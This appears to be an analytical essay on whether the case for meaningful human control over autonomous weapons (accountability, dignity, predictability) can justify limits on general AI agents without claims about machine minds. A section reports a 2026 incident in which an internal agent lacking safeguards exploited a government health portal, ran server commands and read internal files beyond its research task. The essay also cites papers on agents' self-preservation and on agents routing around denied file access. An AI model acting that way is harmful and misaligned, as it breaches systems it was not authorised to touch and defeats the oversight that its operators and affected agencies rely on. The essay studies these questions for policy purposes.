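# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons as a precedent for restricting AI agents

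## What is being compared, and what counts as a claim about machine minds?

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough knowledge, time and power to decide on a weapon's use of force and to answer for it. A British campaign group brought the phrase into use in 2013, and lawyers, campaigners and many governments have since used it to argue for limits on autonomous weapons, without claiming that the weapons have aims of their own. Some researchers now want limits on general AI agents, and they often base their arguments on claims about what the agents want or will come to want. The question is whether the reasons for human control of weapons could also justify limits on agents, without anyone first having to settle what goes on inside a machine.

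### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape or a radar signal. If the reading matches a target profile, a general description of the kind of thing to hit, the weapon strikes. The person who activated the weapon does not choose the particular target, and probably will not know beforehand what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

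A weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence to fit the definition, and a landmine does fit it. A drone that flies itself but leaves the choice of target to a pilot does not, and neither does software that only recommends targets to a commander. As Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), the US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in almost the same terms as the ICRC, so people on opposite sides of the policy dispute mostly agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

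The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, is a good example of the defensive kind. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the gun's control system calculates whether an object on its radar is getting closer, whether the object's present path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects that are heading for the ship within a speed range the crew can adjust. Because public information is limited, SIPRI assumes that guns of this type normally fire without waiting for approval while an operator watches and can abort. The operating principle dates from the Second World War, and at least 89 countries own automatic air defences of some sort.

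The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. Its operators choose the area in advance, and the Harpy then uses a seeker to find a radar by its emissions and attacks it. The original model has no mode in which a human approves the strike. A later version, the Harpy NG, can fly for nine hours and moves on to secondary targets if it finds none of its top-priority ones. It also has a mode that keeps a human in charge. The manufacturer, IAI (2025), still advertises the Harpy as "fully autonomous". SIPRI counted only four loitering weapons in service that could find and attack targets by themselves, all of them Israeli. Germany, Britain and the United States had each started developing similar weapons but dropped them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because autonomous targeting was controversial.

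The two weapons differ in how much a person can do after activation. A Phalanx crew can stop the gun, but no one can intervene once an original Harpy has been launched. Users of both keep the target profile narrow. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and it worries that they are relaxing these limits.

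### General AI agents

A general AI agent is an AI system that carries out many kinds of tasks using tools such as a browser, code, email or payments, and chooses its own intermediate steps. Developers usually build one around a large language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can write both prose and commands for other software. If a user asks an agent to book a conference venue, it might search the web, write a short program to compare prices, email several hotels and pay a deposit, without the user having specified any of these steps.

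The main difference between an AI agent and the Harpy is how much the human specifies in advance. Every task has an authorised scope, meaning the actions, targets and resources that a human has permitted for it. The Harpy's operators must program that scope before launch, including where it may fly, what it may hit and what it will do when it finds a target. An agent's user states an outcome and leaves most of the acts open, so much of the scope may exist only as an assumption in the user's head.

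The two categories also meet in warfare. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes armed forces bringing agents based on language models into intelligence analysis, the merging of data from many sources, and battle management. It identifies four features that make such agents attractive: initiative, interpretation, goal-directedness and a memory that changes as they work. It argues that these features also displace human judgement from the parts of the kill chain (the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it) where the agents operate. Yet an agent that only sorts information and proposes targets could strongly influence who is attacked and still fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person orders the strike.

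### How the demand arose

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after a treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons. In March 2013 a British minister told parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as only a small technical step, and held that this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

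Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) contrasted the two statements. The group observed that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a government could claim "human control" over almost anything. It therefore asked for "meaningful" human control over individual attacks, with three minimum requirements: adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects; a positive human action to start the attack; and accountability for those who assess the information and carry out the attack. Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) dates the paper's publication to 23 April, the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London.

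The phrase travelled quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit Article 36 with its first use and record that it had become a major theme by May 2014 at talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. On the way it lost a piece. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, over some of its functions or over each use of it. The looseness had its uses. Amoroso and Tamburrini think it helped states that disagreed about a ban to talk to each other, though they also call the requirement little more than an empty box. (Recent UN drafts speak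 of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.)

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, base the demand for meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

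Campaigners and lawyers support the demand on three main grounds:

- Accountability: if a weapon kills unlawfully and no human had enough control or foresight, there may be nobody whom a court or anyone else can fairly hold responsible.
- Dignity: a decision to kill a person should come from another human being, because a machine process shuts out in advance any appeal to shared humanity.
- Predictability: people who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot make sure that its attacks respect international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which obliges attackers to spare civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

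### Why the grounds matter for AI

An agency restriction is a limit on what an AI system may do without a human, or on building systems that act on their own. Some of the best-known arguments for such limits start from the machine's aims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) holds that agents are "inherently selected for self-preservation" and that powerful ones would compete with humans. It proposes building a non-agentic system instead. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) warns that an AI system could replace the goal its makers gave it with one harmful to humanity.

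Readers who accept those premises have a strong reason to restrict agents, but many people doubt them, for different reasons. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the evidence that humans could lose control of such systems, rates the scenario as weakly plausible, and concludes that this justifies continued monitoring. Someone could share that judgement about the evidence for an outcome and still believe that today's agents have goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether researchers' current methods can establish that a system has a goal.

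Regulators have to act while the argument about machine goals goes on. They face a harm of unknown probability that might be irreversible, and they have limited staff and money to spread over many risks. If a limit on agents could rest on grounds that both camps accept, its supporters could write the rule without first winning that argument, and the rule would still be justified if they later lost it.

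### The test

A claim about machine minds is a premise saying that a machine has, or lacks, goals, understanding, feelings or moral awareness. An argument for restricting machines may need a positive claim of this sort, a negative one, or none. One sentence of each kind shows the difference:

- Positive: "This agent must not run unsupervised, because it wants to stay switched on and will deceive us to manage it."
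- Negative: "A machine must not choose whom to kill, because it cannot grasp what a life is worth."
- Neutral about minds: "Nobody should launch this weapon over a town, because its operator cannot tell what it will hit."

The test is whether the conclusion still follows when the premise about the machine's mind is removed or reversed. Even if the weapon over the town had a rich inner life, its operator still could not tell what it would hit, so that argument stands. But if the machine choosing whom to kill did understand what a life is worth, the reason given in the second sentence would no longer hold.

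Negative claims, which deny that machines have some mental state, are easy to overlook because they tend to sound like common sense. They are still claims about minds, and anyone who thinks that machines understand things, or soon will, can dispute them. Whether people accept such a claim also depends on which mental state it denies. A researcher who fears that AI systems will pursue their own goals may agree that they have no moral awareness, and may fear them more because of it.

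A claim can also sound as if it is about machine minds when it is partly about law. Horowitz and Scharre write that "machines are not moral agents," which seems to deny machines an inner capacity. But part of the case they build on it is that the laws of war bind humans, so a person who uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime is the criminal and the weapon is the tool. That legal argument holds whatever anyone discovers about machine minds, provided the law continues to bind humans.

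A passage in Article 36's paper is harder to classify. The group argues that the rules of war draw their authority from people who could break them but choose to comply. A machine that lacks this freedom adds nothing to the law by complying, and if a machine had it, hardly anyone would want to deploy a weapon that could choose to violate the law. The argument reaches the same conclusion either way, so it appears neutral about machine minds even though it discusses moral agency. But armies already deploy soldiers who are free to break the law, so the argument needs a further reason why a free machine would be worse than a free soldier, and that reason may well involve a claim about minds.

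### Having a mind and behaving as if pursuing an end

Most of the confusion here arises because people use "goal" both for behavior that looks like pursuing an end and for wanting something. When the Harpy NG fails to find its priority target and turns to the next one on the list, anyone can observe that it behaves as if it were pursuing an end, without supposing that it wants anything. Roff and Moyes use the word in this first sense when they ask that operators be able to understand a system's "goals, subgoals and constraints", all of which humans have set.

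Researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness in language models in two ways. The behavioural approach treats a system as having a goal if that assumption helps explain and predict what the system does. One behavioural measure checks how well a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, predicts the system's choices. Another adjusts for ability, since an agent can fail at a task it is trying to complete. The mechanistic approach looks for states inside the model that correspond to goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two by comparing an agent's actions with both its actual surroundings and its internal representation of them. This can help distinguish an agent that walks into a dead end in a maze because it isn't trying to reach the exit from one that does so because its internal map is wrong.

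*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* finds problems with both behavioural and internal measures of goal-directedness. Behavioural measures depend on assumptions in the researcher's definitions of "goal" and "agent". Internal probes depend on how the researcher interprets the states they detect. In one experiment the paper discusses, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on the internal activity of models that had learned from sparse or dense training signals, and treated sparse signals as the mark of goal-directedness. Such a classifier may distinguish the two training regimes accurately without showing whether either produces a goal.

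These disputes matter much more for claims about what a machine wants than for reports of what it did. If testers deny an agent access to a file and in most runs it finds another way to the same file, that is a finding about behaviour and, for the purposes of the test, implies nothing about minds. It covers only the conditions the testers tried. The 2026 evaluation cites proofs that there are limits on what observers can infer about an agent's goals from its behaviour when its internal model differs from its real environment, or when circumstances shift. Predicting that the agent would do the same in a new setting therefore requires some evidence about that setting, but not a theory of machine desire.

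### In what sense a precedent

In law, a precedent is an earlier decision with authority over later ones, and the weapons debate has produced none for AI agents. IHL governs armed conflict, so it doesn't cover an agent that books hotels. Even autonomous weapons have no dedicated treaty and fall under the general law that applies to every weapon. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reported from the CCW's review conference in late 2026 that states had given their expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, without deciding whether the text it is preparing would be binding. About a month earlier, 163 states had backed a call at the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument, but the CCW works by consensus, so a few governments can hold up an agreement.

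"Precedent" here means both a model for justifying restrictions and a record of experience. The record covers decades of automatic air defence and more than ten years of attempts to put a limit into words. People have already begun to borrow the model. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) calls the weapons concept a useful reference for civilian systems such as self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and judicial assistance. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* cites Christof Heyns, who in 2017 proposed meaningful human control as a guiding principle for AI generally, alongside its own warnings about misaligned goals.

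An argument for human control over autonomous weapons may fail for AI agents for reasons that have nothing to do with minds. It may depend, for instance, on the harm being lethal or on there being a commander whom the law already holds responsible. Each argument therefore needs checking both for what it assumes about the machine and for the features of war it depends on.

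## Does the accountability argument depend on what machines are like inside?

The accountability argument says that an army should not use a weapon if nobody could fairly be held responsible for the unlawful deaths it causes. The best-known version relies on two claims about machine minds. The argument can be made without either claim, but it then supports a weaker conclusion.

### The responsibility gap

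The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, because one of them could have foreseen and controlled its behaviour. If the machine keeps learning while in use, neither of them can. Matthias thought it unjust to blame people for behaviour they could not have predicted, or even to make them pay for it. He thought society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

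Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), a journal article with the same title as Article 36's later paper, turns a similar thought into a case against autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. There was no malfunction and no confusion in the orders. The aircraft had reasons for what it did (perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much), but they were not reasons that could justify the act. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument then runs as follows:

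1. An army fights justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths it causes, above all the deaths of civilians. To kill people without anyone being answerable is to treat them like vermin.
2. The possible candidates are the people who designed and programmed the aircraft, the officer who sent it, and the aircraft itself.
3. The programmers cannot answer for the bombing unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army about the aircraft's limits, and a system that learns from experience can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
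4. The officer cannot answer for it, because the aircraft chose its own target. The officer's orders influenced that choice but did not determine it.
5. The aircraft cannot answer for it either. Only something that we could punish can be morally responsible, punishment has to involve suffering, and it is hard to imagine a machine suffering in a way that would mean anything to a victim's family.
6. So nobody can answer for the bombing, and it would be unethical to use such weapons.

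Sparrow objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths they cause, and he thinks anti-personnel mines share this fault with autonomous weapons. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame.

### Two claims about minds

Sparrow rules out holding the aircraft responsible because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. He accepts that if it could suffer, the argument as he states it would fail, because there would be somebody to punish. He adds that a machine able to suffer in the relevant way would be a moral person, so an army that sent such machines to war would not be sparing its soldiers, because the machines would be soldiers too. That may be a good objection to building them, but it is not about a lack of accountability.

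Some philosophers reject the claim that punishing a machine makes no sense. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls it the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and answers that engineers could one day build robots that respond to moral criticism and blame, so that punishing them would make sense. Whether he is right depends on what such a robot would have to be like inside, and regulators would rather avoid that kind of dispute.

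A fairly simple change repairs the argument, which is to require that *some human*, rather than just *someone*, be able to answer for deaths in war. The UN drafts already take this position, and the campaigners' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes their recognition that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. The argument then no longer depends on whether the aircraft can suffer. The change is not arbitrary, because punishing a soldier who commits a crime on an officer's orders does not clear the officer. Likewise, a machine's guilt would not settle what the people who launched it should answer for.

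Sparrow's other claim about minds is a positive one, which he needs earlier in the argument to clear the humans of responsibility. He supposes that the aircraft is autonomous in a strong sense, meaning that its actions originate in it and reflect its own ends. He describes systems that act on internal states resembling desires, beliefs and values, and holds that when an agent is autonomous in this way, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. He stays agnostic about whether any real weapon fits this description, and compares the weapons of 2007 to long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk that shells will land off target. But the responsibility gap he describes arises only if a machine does fit the description.

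Basing the argument on unpredictability instead, as Matthias did, would make it neutral about minds, since nobody has to say why the machine is unpredictable. But it would also make the officer much harder to excuse. An officer who cannot predict what a weapon will do usually knows that, and can answer for the decision to launch it anyway. This is partly why Sparrow insists that autonomy means more than unpredictability.

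So the neutral version leaves a smaller gap, consisting of harms that no human intended or had reason to expect and that happened although everyone involved took reasonable care. Such harms also occur with ordinary machinery. They will probably be more common with systems that learn, or that choose how to carry out a loosely stated task, but how much more common is an empirical question that neither Sparrow nor Matthias settles.

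### Objections to the gap

Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) argues that the idea of a machine that makes real decisions but bears no responsibility for them is incoherent. If the weapon is a genuine agent, it is responsible for its decisions, and it also has rights and interests. If it isn't, the decisions belong to the people who designed and deployed it, and we should work out each person's share of responsibility as we would in any large institution.

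Sparrow's answer, from 2007, is that child soldiers are a real example of what Robillard thinks impossible. A child with a rifle decides whom to shoot, and may act against the commander's wishes, but does not understand the moral side of killing well enough to deserve punishment. The example shows that the category is coherent, but not that nobody is responsible. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under fifteen and using them in combat. The court did not have to trace each child's killings back to him, because recruiting them was itself a crime. Applied to autonomous weapons, that approach would amount to a ban on deploying them. However, the law against child soldiers exists largely to protect the children, and a weapon would need that protection only if it had a mind.

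Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) accept that a well-made weapon will sometimes kill the wrong people without anyone being to blame, but deny that this makes the weapon impermissible. They compare it to a bridge, which engineers build to withstand storms up to a certain strength. If an extraordinary storm destroys a bridge that met a sensible standard, there may be nobody to blame, and we don't conclude that we should stop building bridges. Simpson and Müller judge a weapon by whether it distributes risk fairly, which it might do if it exposed civilians to no more danger than human soldiers would. In their view, governments then have a duty to regulate how manufacturers design and build the weapons.

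I find this objection more damaging to Sparrow than the charge of incoherence, since he already concedes that some deaths in war have no culprit. But it works only if somebody sets a tolerable failure rate and tests the weapon against it in conditions like those where it will be used. Engineers have long records of storms and of how steel behaves, but nobody has such a record for a new weapon in a city where it has never been used. An enemy also has good reason to create conditions that the testers did not try.

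Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders can be responsible for what autonomous weapons do. On his account, a commander controls an outcome if the commander could give an order that would reliably bring it about, and it would not happen without that order. This kind of control does not require the subordinate to be mindless. Human soldiers have desires and make choices, and we still hold officers responsible for what their troops do under orders. So even if a weapon had ends of its own, its commander could still be responsible.

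In Sparrow's example, the officer only sent the aircraft into action. The aircraft itself decided to bomb the surrendering soldiers, and nothing in the example suggests that the officer's order would reliably lead to their deaths. The officer therefore controlled only the risk of such an attack. An officer can be held accountable for taking an unreasonable risk, but that is a lesser wrong than ordering a massacre, and taking a reasonable risk may not be wrong at all.

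The legal doctrine of command responsibility does not fit machines neatly either. Under it, superiors are guilty if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, which a machine legally cannot do. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a post by the philosopher John Danaher on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might work instead.

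Wood (2026) denies that there is a gap even for weapons that nobody can recall after launch. People remain in control of what follows if they set the operating limits and targeting parameters beforehand and tie each deployment to a particular human decision. Wood compares this to a thermostat that has learned to keep its owner comfortable. If the owner wears a thick sweater on the day a sick colleague visits, the thermostat will cool the room and the colleague will suffer. The thermostat had no information about the owner's reasons for keeping the room warm, but the owner set it up and should have thought about the visitor.

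Wood also assumes that present and near-future systems are not agents and do not really decide anything, but the argument doesn't seem to depend on this claim about minds. Even if the thermostat had preferences, its owner would still be responsible so long as it stayed within the settings. The argument depends on the limits holding and on the person who set them understanding what they allowed. The Harpy's operators can often meet both conditions, but someone who asks a general agent to "research medical spending" has set hardly any limits.

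Some philosophers think an accountability gap can be acceptable. Danaher argued in 2022 that some decisions are tragic, in that every option wrongs somebody, and that people often blame the decision-maker too harshly. Handing a few of these decisions to machines could spare humans that burden. This argument may have some merit for decisions such as how to ration scarce medical care. It is much less attractive for armies, because they would escape blame while the people they bombed lost any chance of having someone answer for it.

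### The supervisor who takes the blame

An obvious response is to put a person in charge and make that person responsible. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that someone of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. That person at least volunteers, and a general who stood to lose a career might think harder before approving a weapon.

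But accepting blame for an act does not make someone guilty of it. If the general took every reasonable precaution, the punishment would satisfy a demand for a culprit but fall on someone who was not guilty. Sparrow thought that autonomous weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill, if nobody answers for the deaths, or to the officer who has to answer for something he or she could not control.

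The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve was stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant, but the operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel showed that the system had sent it the signal to close. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, although the designers had given them a misleading panel.

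The same could easily happen with general agents. Suppose a firm's agent pays invoices and an employee has to approve each payment. The employee sees four hundred requests a day, each with a one-line summary that the agent wrote. One of them turns out to be a fraud. The approval log has the employee's name on it, so the firm has somebody to blame, but that person had neither the time nor the information to catch the mistake. The responsibility gap exists because no human had enough control or foresight, and writing a name in a log supplies neither. (How well supervisors do when they have a real chance to intervene is something that experimenters have measured.)

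Sparrow noticed the same problem in fighter aircraft, where software turns radar data into icons marking friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision to fire but relies on the icons. If the icons are wrong, we have to ask who is responsible for the information as well as who fired.

### Guilt and liability

So far the argument has been about guilt, but most harms that general agents cause will raise the question of who should pay. Serious crimes generally require a culpable state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Civil liability often requires only carelessness, and strict liability does not require even that. A person who keeps a tiger has to pay if it mauls a neighbour, however good the cage was. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the English courts applied a similar rule to a mill owner whose new reservoir had flooded a neighbouring mine.

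The owner of a tiger or a reservoir is liable for the harm it causes because he or she brought something dangerous onto the land for his or her own purposes. This is a clear example of a rule that is neutral about minds, since the courts did not need to consider that a tiger presumably wants things and a reservoir does not.

Insurance can fill the remaining gaps. Many countries require drivers to carry it so that victims receive compensation even if the driver has no money. In Britain, an industry body also compensates people injured by untraced drivers. War has a similar form of civil liability, since a state that violates IHL may owe compensation whether or not a court convicts one of its soldiers.

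Matthias would object that it is unjust to make people pay for what they could not foresee. But strict liability places the cost of an activity on the party who chose to carry it out and usually profits from it, without implying that they did anything wrong. That party can also do more than the victim to reduce the risk, for example by giving an agent fewer permissions or not using one at all.

Companies complicate the contrast between guilt and liability. A company cannot suffer in Sparrow's sense, yet courts in many countries convict companies of crimes and fine them. This may not be punishment in the full moral sense, but it shows that courts already hold some defendants to account without asking what they feel.

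### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, which gave officials and the company a chance to work out who was responsible for what. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

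OpenAI later explained that the model had found a flaw that let it run commands on the server through the public part of the portal, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

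OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what the company described as billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after the security team documented it. OpenAI emailed the notice to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later. According to Information Age, the news reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

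Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he complained about the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney after Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to attend. Kwon opened with an apology, and The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* quotes him as saying that the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he called the company's response "not good enough"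 and said it was better to inform people early, even with partial information. He also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

Kwon therefore answered for two different things, the delay and the intrusion. The delay was an ordinary human failure: people at OpenAI knew about the breach and did not tell the agency for four weeks. We don't need a theory of autonomous machines to hold the company responsible for that. The intrusion is closer to what Matthias had in mind, because nobody seems to have ordered it or known about it while it was happening. Even so, OpenAI had built the agent, set its task and run it without the usual safeguards, so there was no serious doubt that OpenAI should explain what happened.

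Responsibility will be harder to assign in many later cases than in this one. With a commercial agent, one company may train the model, another may build the product, and a customer may give the instruction. Each could plausibly hold the others responsible, much as the programmers and the officer could in Sparrow's argument.

Criminal responsibility was less clear. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law, although no court has ruled on this. It also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of a prosecution therefore doesn't prove a gap in the law.

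There are reasons to suspect an accountability gap, though. Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intends to cause the access and knows that it is unauthorised. According to the public account, no human at OpenAI intended this access, and the agent is not a legal person. Prosecutors can sometimes attribute fault to a company by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, but nobody has tested that argument here.

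In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a proposed "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The government has not released the full review, and the offence is still only under consideration.

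Australia already has an offence of this type for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery. The company answers for a person who paid a bribe, and that person normally has a guilty mind. An offence about AI models would need to define harmful conduct by what the model did, because otherwise a prosecutor would have to prove what the model intended. Reporting rules will need the same care. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review recommends that the government consider mandatory reports of "misaligned behaviour". An engineer can check such a report against the task and the logs if the term means behaviour outside the authorised scope, but if it means that the model has the wrong goals, every report could turn into an argument about machine minds.

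The people who dealt with the breach didn't have to settle that argument. Officials called the agent "rogue", which may suggest a will of its own, but none of their questions to OpenAI depended on whether it had one. They wanted to know what the agent had accessed, when the company had found out, and why it had taken so long to tell them.

### A ban or a duty to pay?

For most of what general agents do, accountability supports a duty to assign liability but not a ban on autonomy. If an agent books the wrong hotel or deletes a customer's files, the victim mainly needs compensation and an explanation. The law can secure both by deciding in advance which company is liable, however much freedom the agent has.

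This duty is demanding because victims cannot claim for harms they never discover. Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, and The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell the government. Companies would have to keep records that let them reconstruct what an agent did, review those records promptly, and report breaches by a deadline. They would also need enough money or insurance to pay claims. A regulator could reasonably forbid a company to run an agent until the company met these conditions. That would be an agency restriction, but well-prepared companies could satisfy it.

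The case for a ban is stronger for weapons than for AI agents, because compensation cannot undo a death and because a war crime calls for a guilty person in a way that a deleted file does not. Even in war, the version of the argument that assumes nothing about what machines are like inside counts against weapons whose behavior their users cannot foresee and limit, but gives little reason to ban a Phalanx gun firing at missiles over open sea.

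Some uses of general agents could come closer to the military case. An agent that controlled part of a power grid might cause deaths, or damage far beyond what its operator could pay. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so liability gives it too little financial reason to guard against a loss ten times that size. A regulator would then have grounds to restrict in advance what the agent may do, based on the size of the possible harm and the operator's ability to pay.

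## Is the objection to machines deciding who dies an objection about minds?

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills only lawful targets, and an officer is ready to answer for every death. Many people would still object because a machine would be deciding which human beings die. This objection is called the dignity argument, and philosophers and lawyers have defended versions of it that differ in how much they assume about what a machine is like inside.

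### What a machine cannot grasp

The simplest version of the objection is that a machine does not understand what it is doing when it kills. The philosopher Peter Asaro used it in 2012 as part of a case for banning autonomous weapons. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, he argues that machines cannot take the place of human combatants because they currently cannot appreciate the intrinsic value of a human being or give reasons for what they do. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they lack both morality and mortality.

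Saying that machines lack morality is a negative claim about their minds, but saying that they lack mortality is not, since a machine could have a rich inner life and still be unable to die. It is hard to see, though, why being able to die should qualify anyone to kill. Presumably the idea is that only a mortal being understands what it is taking from its victim, in which case the mortality objection is also about what machines can understand.

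The objection that machines do not understand the value of a life would fail if a machine did understand it. Supporters often present the objection as a matter of principle, but it depends on the state of the technology. There is also no agreed way to tell whether a machine has this understanding. A language model can already write a moving letter of condolence. Some people will see the beginnings of understanding in the letter and others only imitation, and a regulator has no test that would satisfy both.

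*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes another of Asaro's arguments, that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." He argues that a system of justice for human beings has to rely on human judgement. If we suppose that machines do have minds, this argument holds up better, because a machine that understood everything a judge understands would still not be human. But Asaro's supporters then have to explain why the judgement must be human rather than merely good. They could say that people should be answerable only to those who live under the same laws, which is part of the appeal of trial by jury.

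### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) hold that it would be wrong to deploy autonomous weapons even if the weapons made moral decisions just as good as ours, because a weapon still could not act for the right reasons. This account of their view comes from *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short paper that disputes their argument.

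One argument against autonomous weapons compares two imagined soldiers. One is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations but follows the rules. The other hates an ethnic group and joins a just war against a country where many of its members live, but kills only enemy combatants. Most people would be uneasy about sending either of them to fight. Since both act as a good soldier would, the unease must come from their reasons or lack of them. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it kills legitimate targets without being moved by the reasons that make them legitimate.

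This version depends on the claim that machines lack certain mental states. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that acting for a reason requires something like a belief that the reason counts, and that no AI has such attitudes. They say explicitly that this contradicts Sparrow's 2007 article. Campaigners therefore have some difficulty using both arguments against the same weapon, because the argument about responsibility depends on the machine having ends of its own, while the argument about acting for reasons depends on it having none.

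Defenders of the weapons use the same negative claim. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that the robots of the near future cannot commit war crimes, but can only malfunction or make mistakes, because they do not choose their own principles and "inherit their goals from us."

*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022) accepts that weapons have no reasons but counts this as an advantage. Real soldiers probably act for the right reasons most of the time, but nobody can guarantee that they will. The paper argues that a weapon incapable of acting for a wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who might, and that only ideal troops would be better than the weapon. Purves and his co-authors had a partial answer. An army cannot screen out every sociopath, but foreseeing that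 a few will get in is different from deciding to deploy them in large numbers. This explains why we tolerate some bad soldiers, but it doesn't show whether killing for no reason is better or worse than killing out of hatred, and people's intuitions about that probably differ.

Cogley, whose robots would respond to blame, disputes the negative claim. A robot useful for telling combatants from non-combatants must make the same distinctions that soldiers make. But the sociopath can make those distinctions too. Cogley's robot would satisfy Purves and his co-authors only if they accepted a functional definition of having reasons, one based on what a system can do, and they clearly want more than that.

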